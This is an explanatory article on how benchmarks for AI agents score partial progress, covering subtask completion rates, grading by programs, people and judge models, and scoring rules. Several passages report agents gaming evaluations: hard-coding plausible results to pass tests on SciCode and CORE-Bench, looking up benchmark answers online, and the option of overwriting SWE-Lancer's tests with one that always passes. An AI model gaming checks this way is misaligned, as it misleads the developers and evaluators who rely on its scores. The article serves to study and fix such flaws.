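# Subtask completion rates for AI agents: how benchmark design shapes reported capability

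## What a subtask completion rate is and why benchmarks report it

A subtask completion rate is the share of a task's parts that an AI agent completes, averaged over its attempts. Researchers report it alongside the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task. The two rates can differ widely for the same agent, so the choice between them affects how capable the agent looks.

An agent here means an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to what they return. A task is a job with a checkable goal, such as planning a trip within a budget or repairing a broken data pipeline. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task (robotics papers usually call this an "episode"). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. Many benchmarks divide each task into subtasks, which papers also call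 steps, checkpoints, milestones, subgoals or rubric items. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, scores each subtask separately. The stated maximum is the total number of subtasks or points listed for a task in the benchmark, and it is the denominator of the score.

Take a task with K subtasks and an agent that makes N runs at it, completing c₁ subtasks in the first run, c₂ in the second, and so on. Then:

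subtask completion rate = (c₁/K + c₂/K + … + c_N/K) / N

success rate = (number of runs in which c = K) / N

*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, defines its two main measures this way. Its designers fix the list of required subgoals before the run starts, even for tasks where the agent receives some instructions during the run. An agent that stalls early therefore loses marks for subgoals it may never have been given.

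### An example in eight steps

Suppose a task has eight steps that must be done in order, and an agent tries it five times. It completes all eight steps in one run, stops after five steps in two runs, after four in another and after three in the last. In total, it completes 25 of 40 possible steps.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask completion rate | 25 of 40 steps, a mean of 5 of 8 | 62.5% | How far does an average run get? |
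| Success rate | 1 of 5 runs | 20% | How often does the agent finish? |
| Best run | 8 of 8 steps | 100% | Has the agent ever done it? |

All three values are correct, and all three describe the same agent and the same five runs. A company that wants to hand the job over and walk away should care about the 20%. Somebody who worries that the agent could do the job even once, perhaps because the job is breaking into a computer network, should look at the best run. The 62.5% settles neither question. An agent that completed exactly five steps in every run would also average 62.5%, with a success rate of zero and a best run of 62.5%, so there is no way to work back from the mean to the other two. (The chance that several runs in a row all succeed, which researchers write as pass^k, is a separate quantity again.)

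Careful benchmarks report more than one number. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports both a success rate and a progress score because a success rate alone leaves out how far the failed runs got, while a progress score alone can reward work that never completes the task. It allows a progress score of 100 only when the run succeeds.

### When every agent scores zero

Even if people want agents to finish tasks, partial credit is useful because it can distinguish between agents on hard tasks that none of them finish, where every success rate is zero. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of a two-hour task with ten subtasks, where an agent that completes eight and an agent that completes one both score zero. A developer who improved the second agent until it matched the first would see no change in the success rate.

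*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing experiments, repairing software and playing games through to the end. The average run lasted 89 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A program scored each subtask from 0 to 1 and combined the results into a task score on the same scale. Ten of the 17 models got a full score on no task. The paper also counted tasks as solved at a score of 0.95, but Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 still solved none, although their mean scores were 0.25 and 0.10.

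Of the 782 runs, 50 scored 0.95 or higher and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 scored in between, and pass/fail scoring would have counted them as failures along with the 241.

Among the models that solved exactly one task at 0.95, mean scores ran from 0.27 to 0.32. With a single run per task, a gap that small could easily be luck. The ranking by mean score also differs from the ranking by tasks solved (the rank correlation is 0.74, where 1 would mean identical order), so partial credit does more than break ties and measures something related to, but different from, the number of tasks solved.

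The subtask completion rate also varies less than the success rate when there are few runs. If the one perfect run in the eight-step example had stopped after five steps, the success rate would have fallen from 20% to zero, while the subtask completion rate would have fallen from 62.5% to 55%.

Agents can also earn most of their partial credit on the easy parts of a task. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested small models on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up travel information, such as flights and hotels, and writes an itinerary. Before any training on the task, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had success rates of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1%. They passed 30%, 47% and 56% of the "commonsense" checks, which include logical consistency and not inventing facts, but only 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.7% of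 the checks on hard constraints, such as keeping to the budget. Someone who saw only the commonsense scores, which rose steadily with model size, would have thought the largest model was about halfway to planning a trip.

### From rescue robots to web agents

Robotics faced the problem early because robots often fail. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held from 2012 to 2015, asked teams to build robots for disaster response. At the trials in December 2013, the robots attempted eight tasks worth up to four points each, including driving a vehicle, climbing a ladder and connecting a fire hose. The programme manager, Gill Pratt, correctly predicted that no team would earn all 32 points; the best team earned 27. If only perfect scores had counted, the trials would have had no winner and no way to rank the teams.

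At the finals in June 2015, three of the 23 teams in the results table completed all eight tasks, four completed none, and the rest were spread in between. The organisers could still use the task count to rank the middle of the field, but they now had to use time to break the tie among the three leaders.

Benchmarks for learned agents took up the same idea in simulation. In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) tested a baseline model on household chores, and it finished under 5% of tasks but did better on isolated subgoals. Benchmarks for web agents followed. *Mind2Web* (2023) paired tasks on websites with hand-annotated sequences of actions, so researchers could score each step. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) sets out the scoring rules. A step succeeds if the agent picks the right element on the page and performs the right action on it, and a task succeeds only if every step does.

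Scoring an agent against a recorded route can miss valid solutions, because there is often more than one way to complete a task on a website. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) notes that such scores are only a lower bound on the true success rate, and cites an agent whose score rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it online instead.

In 2024 several groups built measures of partial progress into benchmarks for language model agents. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a "progress rate" for settings where most models almost never succeeded. *AgentQuest* (2024) added a progress rate and a repetition rate, on the grounds that final success gives developers little idea why an agent fails or how to fix it. By the 2025 survey, task progress was a standard measure alongside task success rate.

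Benchmarks from 2026 apply subtask completion rates to much longer jobs, such as Li and colleagues' 89-minute runs. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests whether web agents can organise and present what they find. It calls the success rate alone "too coarse" for tasks this hard and adds three measures of partial success that vary in strictness.

### What people use it for

The first use is to find where runs fail. In the eight-step example, all five runs complete steps one to three, four complete step four, three complete step five, and only one completes step six. A developer with time to fix one thing would start with step six, because two of the three runs that reached it failed there. The 20% success rate does not show where runs fail. *WebSuite* (2024) reports web-agent results this way, with a completion rate for each checkpoint and the number of trials behind it in brackets.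 That number can fall at later checkpoints because some runs never reach them.

Knowing where an agent failed can change the diagnosis. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examines agents on long computer-security tasks, including one that tests whether an agent can use a state it reached earlier in the run. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on this task, and the checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach the state. Without them, the result looked like a weakness at reusing the state, and training the model to do that better would have been wasted effort.

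Li and colleagues found a different kind of failure. In 124 of their runs, the agent stopped on its own with the task unsolved. A developer could see that from a log of stopping times, but would need the partial scores to see that 14 of these runs had reached 0.75 or higher. In those 14, the agent had done most of the work but quit before it satisfied the hidden checks. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 when it stopped early. A developer would fix an agent that gives up at the start differently from one that fails to check nearly finished work.

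Safety researchers value subtask completion rates mainly for early warning. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model is approaching a level of skill that could enable severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that such tests should ideally detect gradual improvement, for instance through milestones within a task, instead of only recording a pass or fail. Developers cannot run these tests constantly, so they set a safety buffer, which is a lower mark that a model should reach some months before the real threshold, leaving time to prepare safeguards. If a test measures only whether the model finishes the whole dangerous task, developers get no warning until the model already has the capability.

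The case for this is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Li and colleagues counted 90 near-misses, runs that scored at least 0.75 but less than 0.95, and 50 passes. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but had five near-misses, the best scoring 0.94. The researchers expect improvement to appear in near-misses before it appears in the pass rate. They may well be right, but a single snapshot of 17 models cannot establish it. Testing it would require following successive models on the same tasks to see whether one generation's near-misses become the next generation's passes.

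The last use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and rewards strengthen the behavior that led to the better ones. If only finished tasks are rewarded, an agent that never finishes one has nothing to learn from. Milestone rewards let it learn from partial progress. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that a training method with milestone rewards raised the success rate of the open model Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks.

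Most of that jump has little to do with milestones. Training on demonstrations alone brought the same model to 30.9%, and WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, brought it to 35.1%. The fair comparison is 43.0% against 35.1%, a difference of about 13 tasks. That is still a decent gain, and partial credit cannot explain it because the figures count only finished tasks.

Wu and colleagues got a much smaller effect on TravelPlanner. They trained models with a reward that added up all the partial scores, and trained others with a reward for complete success only:

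| Model size | Success rate, partial-credit reward | Success rate, all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 62.8% | 60.9% |

A staged reward, which began with partial credit and moved to all-or-nothing, did best for the two smaller models (34.9% and 49.9%) and worst for the largest. One likely reason for the narrow gaps is that all these models had first learned from successful examples and already finished between 7% and 20% of tasks when reinforcement learning began, so even the all-or-nothing reward had some successes to reinforce. There would have been almost none if reinforcement learning had started from the untrained models, whose success rates were roughly zero.

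Partial credit can also guide changes to an agent without retraining the model. *SkillGLoW* (2026) describes a method in which agents build and revise a store of skills, using partial scores to decide which revisions to keep. Full success was too sparse a signal for this, because a single task flipping from fail to pass could decide whether a revision was kept. The paper's headline results still use full success.

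## Dividing a task into subtasks and checking each one

To count completed subtasks, a benchmark designer has to divide the task into parts and decide how to tell when an agent has finished each one. Two designers could make these choices differently and give the same run quite different scores.

### Six kinds of subtask

Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, built a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, and one of those tasks shows the options well. The agent has to read a chat history in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, and create a file named "Client Meeting Update" saying that a meeting has moved to next Thursday. A designer could divide this job in at least six ways:

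| Type of subtask | Example | What it assumes about the route | A valid route nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered step | Open the chat, then click "New file", then type the name | There is one correct sequence | Fails wherever it departs from the sequence |
| Required action | View the chat history at some point | Every good route includes this action | Fails if it skips the action |
| Condition on the final state | A file with the right name exists | Nothing | Passes, if the check covers every valid ending |
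| Rubric item | The file gives the meeting's new day | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording and the grader |
| Successive request | Create the file; later, add a list of attendees | Nothing within a request, but the requests have a fixed order | Passes, but early choices affect later requests |
| Item in a dependency graph | The text counts only if the file exists | Some parts must come before others | Passes unless it skips a prerequisite |

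Ordered steps are the strictest type and can greatly understate an agent's ability, as they did for the web agent whose score rose from 12% to 36% in online testing. Most newer benchmarks mix the other types. For the Nextcloud task, Kerboua and colleagues wrote two required actions and two conditions on the final state. One of the actions is typing a name for a new file. Several agents in the study could also write a file on their own machine and upload it. An agent that did so would leave a perfect file in the right place, but on a literal reading it would fail the required action and therefore the whole task.

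Benchmark designers include required actions among the checks because a correct answer does not prove that the agent did the work. Kerboua and colleagues removed the audio and video tools and reran 43 tasks that depend on a recording's content. Claude Opus 5.5 still passed 14% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one, which the researchers attributed to a correct guess.

Grading by conditions on the final state lets an agent take any route, but the designer has to anticipate every acceptable outcome. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. In its example, an agent attacks a website. The attack can succeed in several ways, such as by knocking the site offline, and the grader has to recognise all of them. The paper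 also recommends checking for unwanted changes, since an agent can edit the right file and damage others on the way.

A rubric item is a statement in plain language that a grader marks as true or false. It can describe an action, a result, or a quality that is hard to test with a program. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which open-source maintainers define what they would accept into their own code. Its graders combine rubric items with ordinary software tests.

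People often ask a coding agent for a program and then for a series of changes, and benchmarks that make successive requests come closer to this use. SlopCodeBench, which appears in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboards, has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. Each new request builds on the agent's own earlier code, so a poor design at the second checkpoint can cause trouble at the fifth. The leaderboard grades the same work by three standards. GPT 5.6 Sol solved 28 of the 196 checkpoints on the strict count, 63 on the isolated count and 139 on the core count, so its score was about five times higher under the most lenient standard than under the strictest.

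A dependency graph records which subtasks build on which. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues used one for each of the 55 tasks in DevAI, a benchmark of small AI development jobs with 365 requirements in total. In one task, the agent must write a script that hides text in images and save it at a specified file location, then save images at a specified resolution, then make images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before. If a requirement counts only when those it depends on are met, an agent that hid the word perfectly in images of the wrong resolution would get credit only for the script. If it had also saved the script in the wrong folder, it would get no credit.

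That dependency is a judgement by the designers, because hiding a word does not require a particular resolution. Other dependencies are inherent in the task, since an agent cannot, for example, plot results it has not computed. Designers have to decide case by case which dependencies to include, and a graph with too many links brings back some of the rigidity of ordered steps.

### Getting to a subtask or starting from it

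Designers also have to decide where the agent starts each subtask. In the eight-step example, an agent got credit for step six only if it had reached that step on its own. A designer could instead complete the first five steps correctly, hand over to the agent and test step six alone. The two tests can give very different results. ALFRED, the 2019 benchmark of simulated household chores, illustrates this because Shridhar and colleagues published both kinds of result.

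The ALFRED benchmark scores an agent's own run by the share of "goal conditions" met when the run ends, which a program checks. The task of putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four: a potato has been sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and a hot slice is on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter scores 50%. Tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average.

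For the separate test, the simulator replays an expert's actions up to the start of a "sub-goal", such as walking to the potato or heating it, and then the agent takes over. Tasks have about 7.5 of these on average. The best model's results were:

| Measure | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks finished | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Goal conditions met in the agent's own run | 10.0% | 6.9% |
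| Goal conditions, weighted by path length | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Sub-goals completed after the expert's steps, weighted by path length | 68% | 46% |

Path weighting gives slow runs less credit, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the expert gets half the score. The fair comparison in familiar rooms is therefore 7.0% against 68%. People finished 91.0% of the tasks in new rooms and met 94.5% of the goal conditions, so the tasks were reasonable.

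Some of this tenfold gap comes from how Shridhar and colleagues averaged the sub-goals. The 68% is an unweighted mean over eight types, so heating an object or switching one on counts as much as walking or picking something up. In familiar rooms, the model scored 85% on heating and 100% on switching things on, but only 51% on walking to the right place and 32% on picking up the right object. An agent has to walk somewhere and pick something up before it can heat anything, so when the model attempted whole tasks, it seldom reached the sub-goals it was good at.

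The starting position also suggests much of what the agent should do next. For example, an agent holding a potato in front of a microwave needs little instruction. Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of the model without language instructions, and it completed 59% of the sub-goals in familiar rooms even though it finished none of the full tasks.

ALFRED scores have risen a great deal since then. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the best agent by that year finished 40% of tasks in seen rooms and 36% in unseen ones. Researchers still test sub-goals separately to study one skill. *DAIL* (2025), a paper on following ambiguous instructions, tests only ALFRED's walking sub-goals and moves the agent along the expert's path to the start of each. That is a sensible way to study walking, but the result is not the share of a chore that the agent can do unaided.

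### Programs, people and judge models

Programs are the cheapest way to grade subtasks, and they give the same result every time. Some check the final state, for instance by querying a website's database for a booking. Others look for patterns, such as the address of a page the agent visited or a phrase in its answer.

A check that searches for a pattern can pass even when the agent hasn't completed the subtask. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and works out hidden data from the delay. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, but the command appears there whether or not the database runs it. Zhu and colleagues found that this check alone overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

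Kerboua and colleagues combine several graders. If an item has one unambiguous result, a program alone grades it. Otherwise the item goes to a program, then a pattern check, then a judge model, and passes as soon as one of them accepts it. This reduces wrongful fails when a correct solution is one the designers did not expect, but it increases wrongful passes because a wrong solution gets up to three chances to be accepted.

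People can judge things that programs cannot, but they often disagree. Zhuge and colleagues asked three experts to assess what three coding agents had produced on DevAI. Pairs of experts gave different verdicts on about 10% to 30% of the requirements. Sometimes one expert had missed a small but serious bug. In other cases the requirement was ambiguous and both readings were defensible.

The three experts then argued until they reached a consensus, which took 28.5 hours on top of the 58 they had already worked. Compared with that consensus, the least accurate expert was wrong about 24% of one agent's requirements, while a majority vote of the three was wrong about 6%. Because the same three people produced the consensus, this comparison can't reveal mistakes that all of them made.

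Judge models are far cheaper, and their quality varies widely. Zhuge and colleagues compared two judges, a single language model that read the material it was given and an agent that could find and open the relevant files. Without access to the coding agents' activity logs, the single model matched the experts' consensus on 60% to 84% of requirements, depending on the coding agent, and the agent judge matched it on 84% to 90%.

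Even the plain judge's agreement rates make it look better than it is. An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows how many items should have passed. The experts found that OpenHands, one of the coding agents, had met 43% of the requirements. A grader that marked every requirement as unmet would therefore have agreed with them 57% of the time, and the plain judge agreed 60% of the time. The plain judge's best result, 84%, was for MetaGPT, which met only 22% of the requirements, so the same grader would have reached 78%.

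Newer judges agree with human labels more often. Kerboua and colleagues had people label the rubric items in 300 runs, 50 from each of six agents, and found that three judge models matched those labels on 89.5%, 90.5% and 90.6% of items. The researchers chose Qwen 3.6 27B, which matched 89.5%, because anyone can download and run it and because judging all 300 tasks costs less than four dollars.

Agreement varied somewhat between agents, which the average doesn't show. Qwen matched people on 96.9% of items in Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs but on only 83.1% in Gemma 4 31B's. With about 130 items per agent, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A comparison of those two agents would therefore rely on judgments that are less accurate for Gemma than for Gemini.

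### Judges and stronger agents

Uneven accuracy matters most when the errors favour one side. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) looked for this pattern in 35 versions of a coding agent, which used different models or settings and had all tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three judge models read the bug report and the proposed fix, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. These judges marked whole tasks, but benchmarks use the same kind of model to mark rubric items.

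The judges often accepted fixes that had failed the tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of these fixes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The judges also accepted failures more often when the agent was stronger. Li compared failures on the same bug, so that differences in difficulty could not explain the result, and found an average correlation of 0.82 between an agent's true success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failures. The judges accepted failed fixes from the top half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than those from the bottom half.

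The reason is unclear, but a strong agent's wrong fix may look more like a right one. Persuasive summaries written by capable agents do not seem to explain it, because the judges in the main study never saw any. When Li added the agents' closing messages in a randomised experiment, wrongful acceptance changed by less than 1.5 points for every judge, with no consistent direction.

Some of the tests may be faulty. A separate model that saw the official fix disputed the test result for 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted. But it did not dispute results more often for strong agents than for weak ones, so faulty tests probably do not explain the trend.

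The judges still put the 35 agents in roughly the right order. They were much less reliable at telling whether a new version of an agent beats the old one, which is what developers usually want to know. One upgrade to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its test-based success rate by −0.4 points, well within the noise, but GPT-5 mini judged it a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol a gain of 9.6.

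Li also found that one judge reversed the ranking of two models. In the τ-bench benchmark, agents handle customer-service requests under a company's written policy, and a program scores each conversation by checking the final state of the database. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the program, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge.

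Much of the reversal seems to come from a policy rule that forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. Breaking it doesn't change the database, so the program did not penalize it, but the judge was instructed to consider whether the agent followed the policy. Nearly a third of the judge's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited this rule, which was a reasonable objection. The judge was checking a required action while the program was checking the final state, and the designer's choice between the two determined which agent ranked higher.

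Correcting the judge with error rates measured on the previous version of an agent does not help, because the new version makes different mistakes. In the bug-fixing study, this correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current work against trusted labels, which costs more but measures the judge's errors on the work being compared.

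### How small errors add up

Agreement of about 90% is close to what two careful people achieve. In a set of web-agent runs that Li also used, two experts labelled the same 84 runs and agreed on 89.3%. That may be good enough for a single verdict, but the success rate depends on every verdict for a task being right.

Suppose an agent completes all 20 items of a task, and the grader wrongly fails each item 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The agent's subtask completion rate drops only from 100% to 97%, but its success rate drops from 100% to 54%. Longer lists and worse graders make this more severe:

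| Items in the task | 1% wrongly failed | 3% wrongly failed | 10% wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 12% |

*Chance that a perfect run passes every item*

A judge is less likely to make a mistake somewhere in a run when the list of items is short. The runs that Kerboua and colleagues had people label average about 2.6 items each. If a judge is right on 90% of items, it gets every item in such a run right about 76% of the time.

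Real grading errors are not independent, and that can help or hurt. If the grader's mistakes occur mostly in a few confusing runs, more of the other runs are graded without error. If one check is broken, every perfect run of that task fails (see the section on stated maximums for items that nobody can pass). Errors can also spread through dependencies between subtasks. In DevAI's hidden-text task, a grader that wrongly fails the script also denies credit for both sets of images.

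Wrongful passes have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent completes 5 of 20 items and the grader wrongly passes 10% of the other 15. The agent gains 1.5 items on average, which raises its subtask completion rate from 25% to 32.5%, but its chance of passing the whole task stays practically at zero. A grader that makes both kinds of mistake therefore raises the subtask completion rates of weak agents and lowers the whole-task success rates of strong ones, so part of any published gap between the two rates may come from the grader.

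### Unearned credit and denied credit

The arithmetic above covers only accidental errors. Agents also find ways to pass a check without doing the work, and a badly designed check can give credit to an agent that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that did not reliably show whether the agent had done the task. Many had both problems.

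τ-bench's airline tasks are the neatest case. In 38% of them the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all passes every one of these. Its 38% beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Subtask scores have the same weakness in smaller doses, since any item that is already true when the run starts, such as leaving other files alone, gives credit to an agent that never moves.

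Two coding benchmarks had different flaws. SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Without knowing the password, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs. KernelBench measures how well agents write fast code for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

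These faults show what an agent could get away with, but finding out what agents do in practice requires reading the logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then used a language-model tool to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and failures, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

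In eight cases, an agent doing a web research task found the benchmark's answers online, in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific computing benchmarks, SciCode and CORE-Bench, several agents hard-coded plausible-looking results to pass the tests. Eight cases are few, and the researchers do not suggest that most successes were fake, but a success rate would still have counted each of those answers as a legitimate pass.

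The software around the model can also inflate its score. The official τ-bench code includes a ready-made agent that shows the model a few worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark itself. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

The logs also helped explain failures. On two of the benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed tasks. Across all three, agents met an obstacle in the test set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, since an agent can hit a missing file and also misunderstand the question. But a 40% rate gives designers reason to suspect that the score partly measures the set-up.

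A check that relies on a live website can break when the site changes, even if the benchmark stays the same. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and its Chrome section used live websites. By 2025, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this understated one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points, the largest error possible, since the broken tasks made up 28% of the section.

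CORE-Bench is the clearest example of denied credit because its developers regraded it. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, given the code and data. According to the December 2025 post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could do much better than its official 42%. With Claude Code in place of the benchmark team's own agent software, it scored 78%. The team then reviewed the grading, accepted the model's answers on eight tasks, and removed one task whose dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

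The largest single jump, from 42% to 78%, was unrelated to grading, but the remaining 17 points were due to it. To allow for random variation, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. Where the code gave the same result every time, the range was a single number, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were vague enough to allow several valid readings, and the model had often used a correct method that the team had not expected.

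Nobody had noticed the faulty checks in *CORE-Bench Hard* because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was built. A check that wrongly fails correct answers has little visible effect when few answers are correct. As agents improve, such checks cause a growing share of the remaining failures, so the last unsolved tasks can look hard when their checks are actually faulty. The leaderboard now carries a notice that the benchmark is solved.

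The corrections to the model's answers all went in its favour, as one would expect when reviewers look at the tasks an agent failed. Reviewing the passes could have overturned some of them, and Kapoor and colleagues had already found agents hard-coding answers on this benchmark.

Some newer benchmarks check both sides from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published scientific models, follows the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One agent does the research with no access to the final test data, a separate agent computes the score with standard code, and a third reads the log of every run for signs of cheating. The researchers compared this third agent's verdicts with human judgement. Cognition reports that its mix of tests and reviewed rubric items produces 81% fewer wrongful passes than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark. This is the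 company's own figure, and it gives only the relative reduction. An 81% cut would lower a rate of 50% to about 10%, which would still be too high for a task with many items.

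## Combining subtasks into one score

Once a grader has marked every subtask, a benchmark needs a rule for turning the marks into a number. The plain subtask completion rate is the simplest such rule, but many benchmarks use something else. In the eight-step example, the five runs completed 8, 5, 5, 4 and 3 steps. Five common rules give those runs five different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Question it suits |
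|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fraction | 25 of 40 steps | 62.5% | How much of the work gets done? |
| Pass mark of 60% | 3 of 5 runs completed at least 60% of the steps | 60% | How often is the result good enough, if 60% is good enough? |
| Geometric mean | Combines the success rates of the eight steps | 50.2% | Can the agent do every step at least some of the time? |
| Half for progress, half for finishing | 0.5 × 62.5% + 0.5 × 20% | 41.25% | Which agent is better, if finishing matters a lot? |
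| All or nothing | 1 of 5 runs | 20% | How often can someone hand over the job? |

### Fractions, checkpoints and weights

Even the plain fraction can be calculated in two ways. A benchmark can average the fractions for each task, or it can pool the subtasks from all tasks. Suppose an agent completes both subtasks of a short task and 2 of the 18 subtasks of a long one. Averaging by task gives 55.6%, while pooling gives 4 of 20, or 20%. WebArena-Pro averages by task. DevAI, the set of small AI development jobs, pools its requirements, so tasks with more requirements count for more.

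The same choice comes up inside a single task when a benchmark has two levels of subtask. KNOWS, the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, asks web agents to research a topic and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. It divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into smaller steps. For a task with C checkpoints, where checkpoint j has Sⱼ steps and the agent passes kⱼ of them, the four measures are:

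success = 1 if the agent passes every step, otherwise 0

successful checkpoints = (number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ) / C

checkpoint fraction = (k₁/S₁ + … + k_C/S_C) / C

step fraction = (k₁ + … + k_C) / (S₁ + … + S_C)

One task asks for a presentation on the history of video games. It has 22 steps: six for the title slide, eight for the content slides, four for the summary slide and four for the images. Suppose an agent gets the title and summary slides fully right, but passes only two steps on the content slides and three on the images. The table shows its scores next to the real averages of Comet, an AI browser from the company Perplexity, which did best on the benchmark:

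| Measure | Invented slide deck | Comet, all 110 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 2.7% |
| Successful checkpoints | 50% | 35.4% |
| Checkpoint fraction | 75% | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | 68.2% | 64.7% |

The step fraction was lower than the checkpoint fraction for all seven agent set-ups tested, although the paper orders these measures from strictest to loosest, which would make the step fraction the highest. The step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with many steps, so it falls below the checkpoint fraction when agents do worse on those checkpoints. The only fixed order is that success can't exceed successful checkpoints, which can't exceed the checkpoint fraction.

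A stricter measure can also reverse a comparison. GPT-5.5 worked only from a text description of each page, while Claude Opus 4.7 also had screenshots. Opus was very slightly ahead on the checkpoint fraction, at 42.5% to 41.9%, but GPT-5.5 led on the stricter measure, at 20.6% to 16.7%.

Successful checkpoints seem closest to what a user would care about. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, but Comet had completed only 14% of the checkpoints, and the layout was too messy to present. A developer looking for things to fix would still want the step fraction, because it shows small improvements.

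Some benchmarks give subtasks different weights. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with 175 office tasks and assigns points to each checkpoint according to its importance. In one task, which is to set up a database server, the agent gets one point for downloading the code, three for building the program, which requires changing a setting first, and two for getting the server running. An agent that only downloads the code gets 17% of the points, whereas equal weights would give it 33%.

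Weights like these are a matter of opinion, although a second person checked every task's points for consistency. In another task, the agent gets five points for correctly answering all 16 questions on a tax form and three for asking the finance director about two ambiguous ones. An agent that asked the director but filled in the form wrongly would still get three of the eight points, even though the firm couldn't file the form.

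### Subtasks that depend on each other

As a formula, the dependency rule from DevAI's hidden-text task is:

counted = 1 if the subtask passes and all its prerequisites count, otherwise 0

score = (sum of the counted values) / (number of subtasks)

This rule can lower a score sharply. If each of eight steps depends on the one before and an agent fails only step three, it scores 87.5% by the plain fraction but 25% when dependencies are counted.

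Zhuge and colleagues published results both ways for the three coding agents they tested on DevAI in 2024. All three ran on GPT-4o, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but each column below describes one set of outputs with one set of human verdicts:

| Measure | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, counted independently | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
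| Requirements met, with dependencies | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks solved | 0.00% | 1.81% | 1.81% |

GPT-Pilot's score could therefore be 44.80%, 28.96% or 1.81%. The last figure is a single task out of 55.

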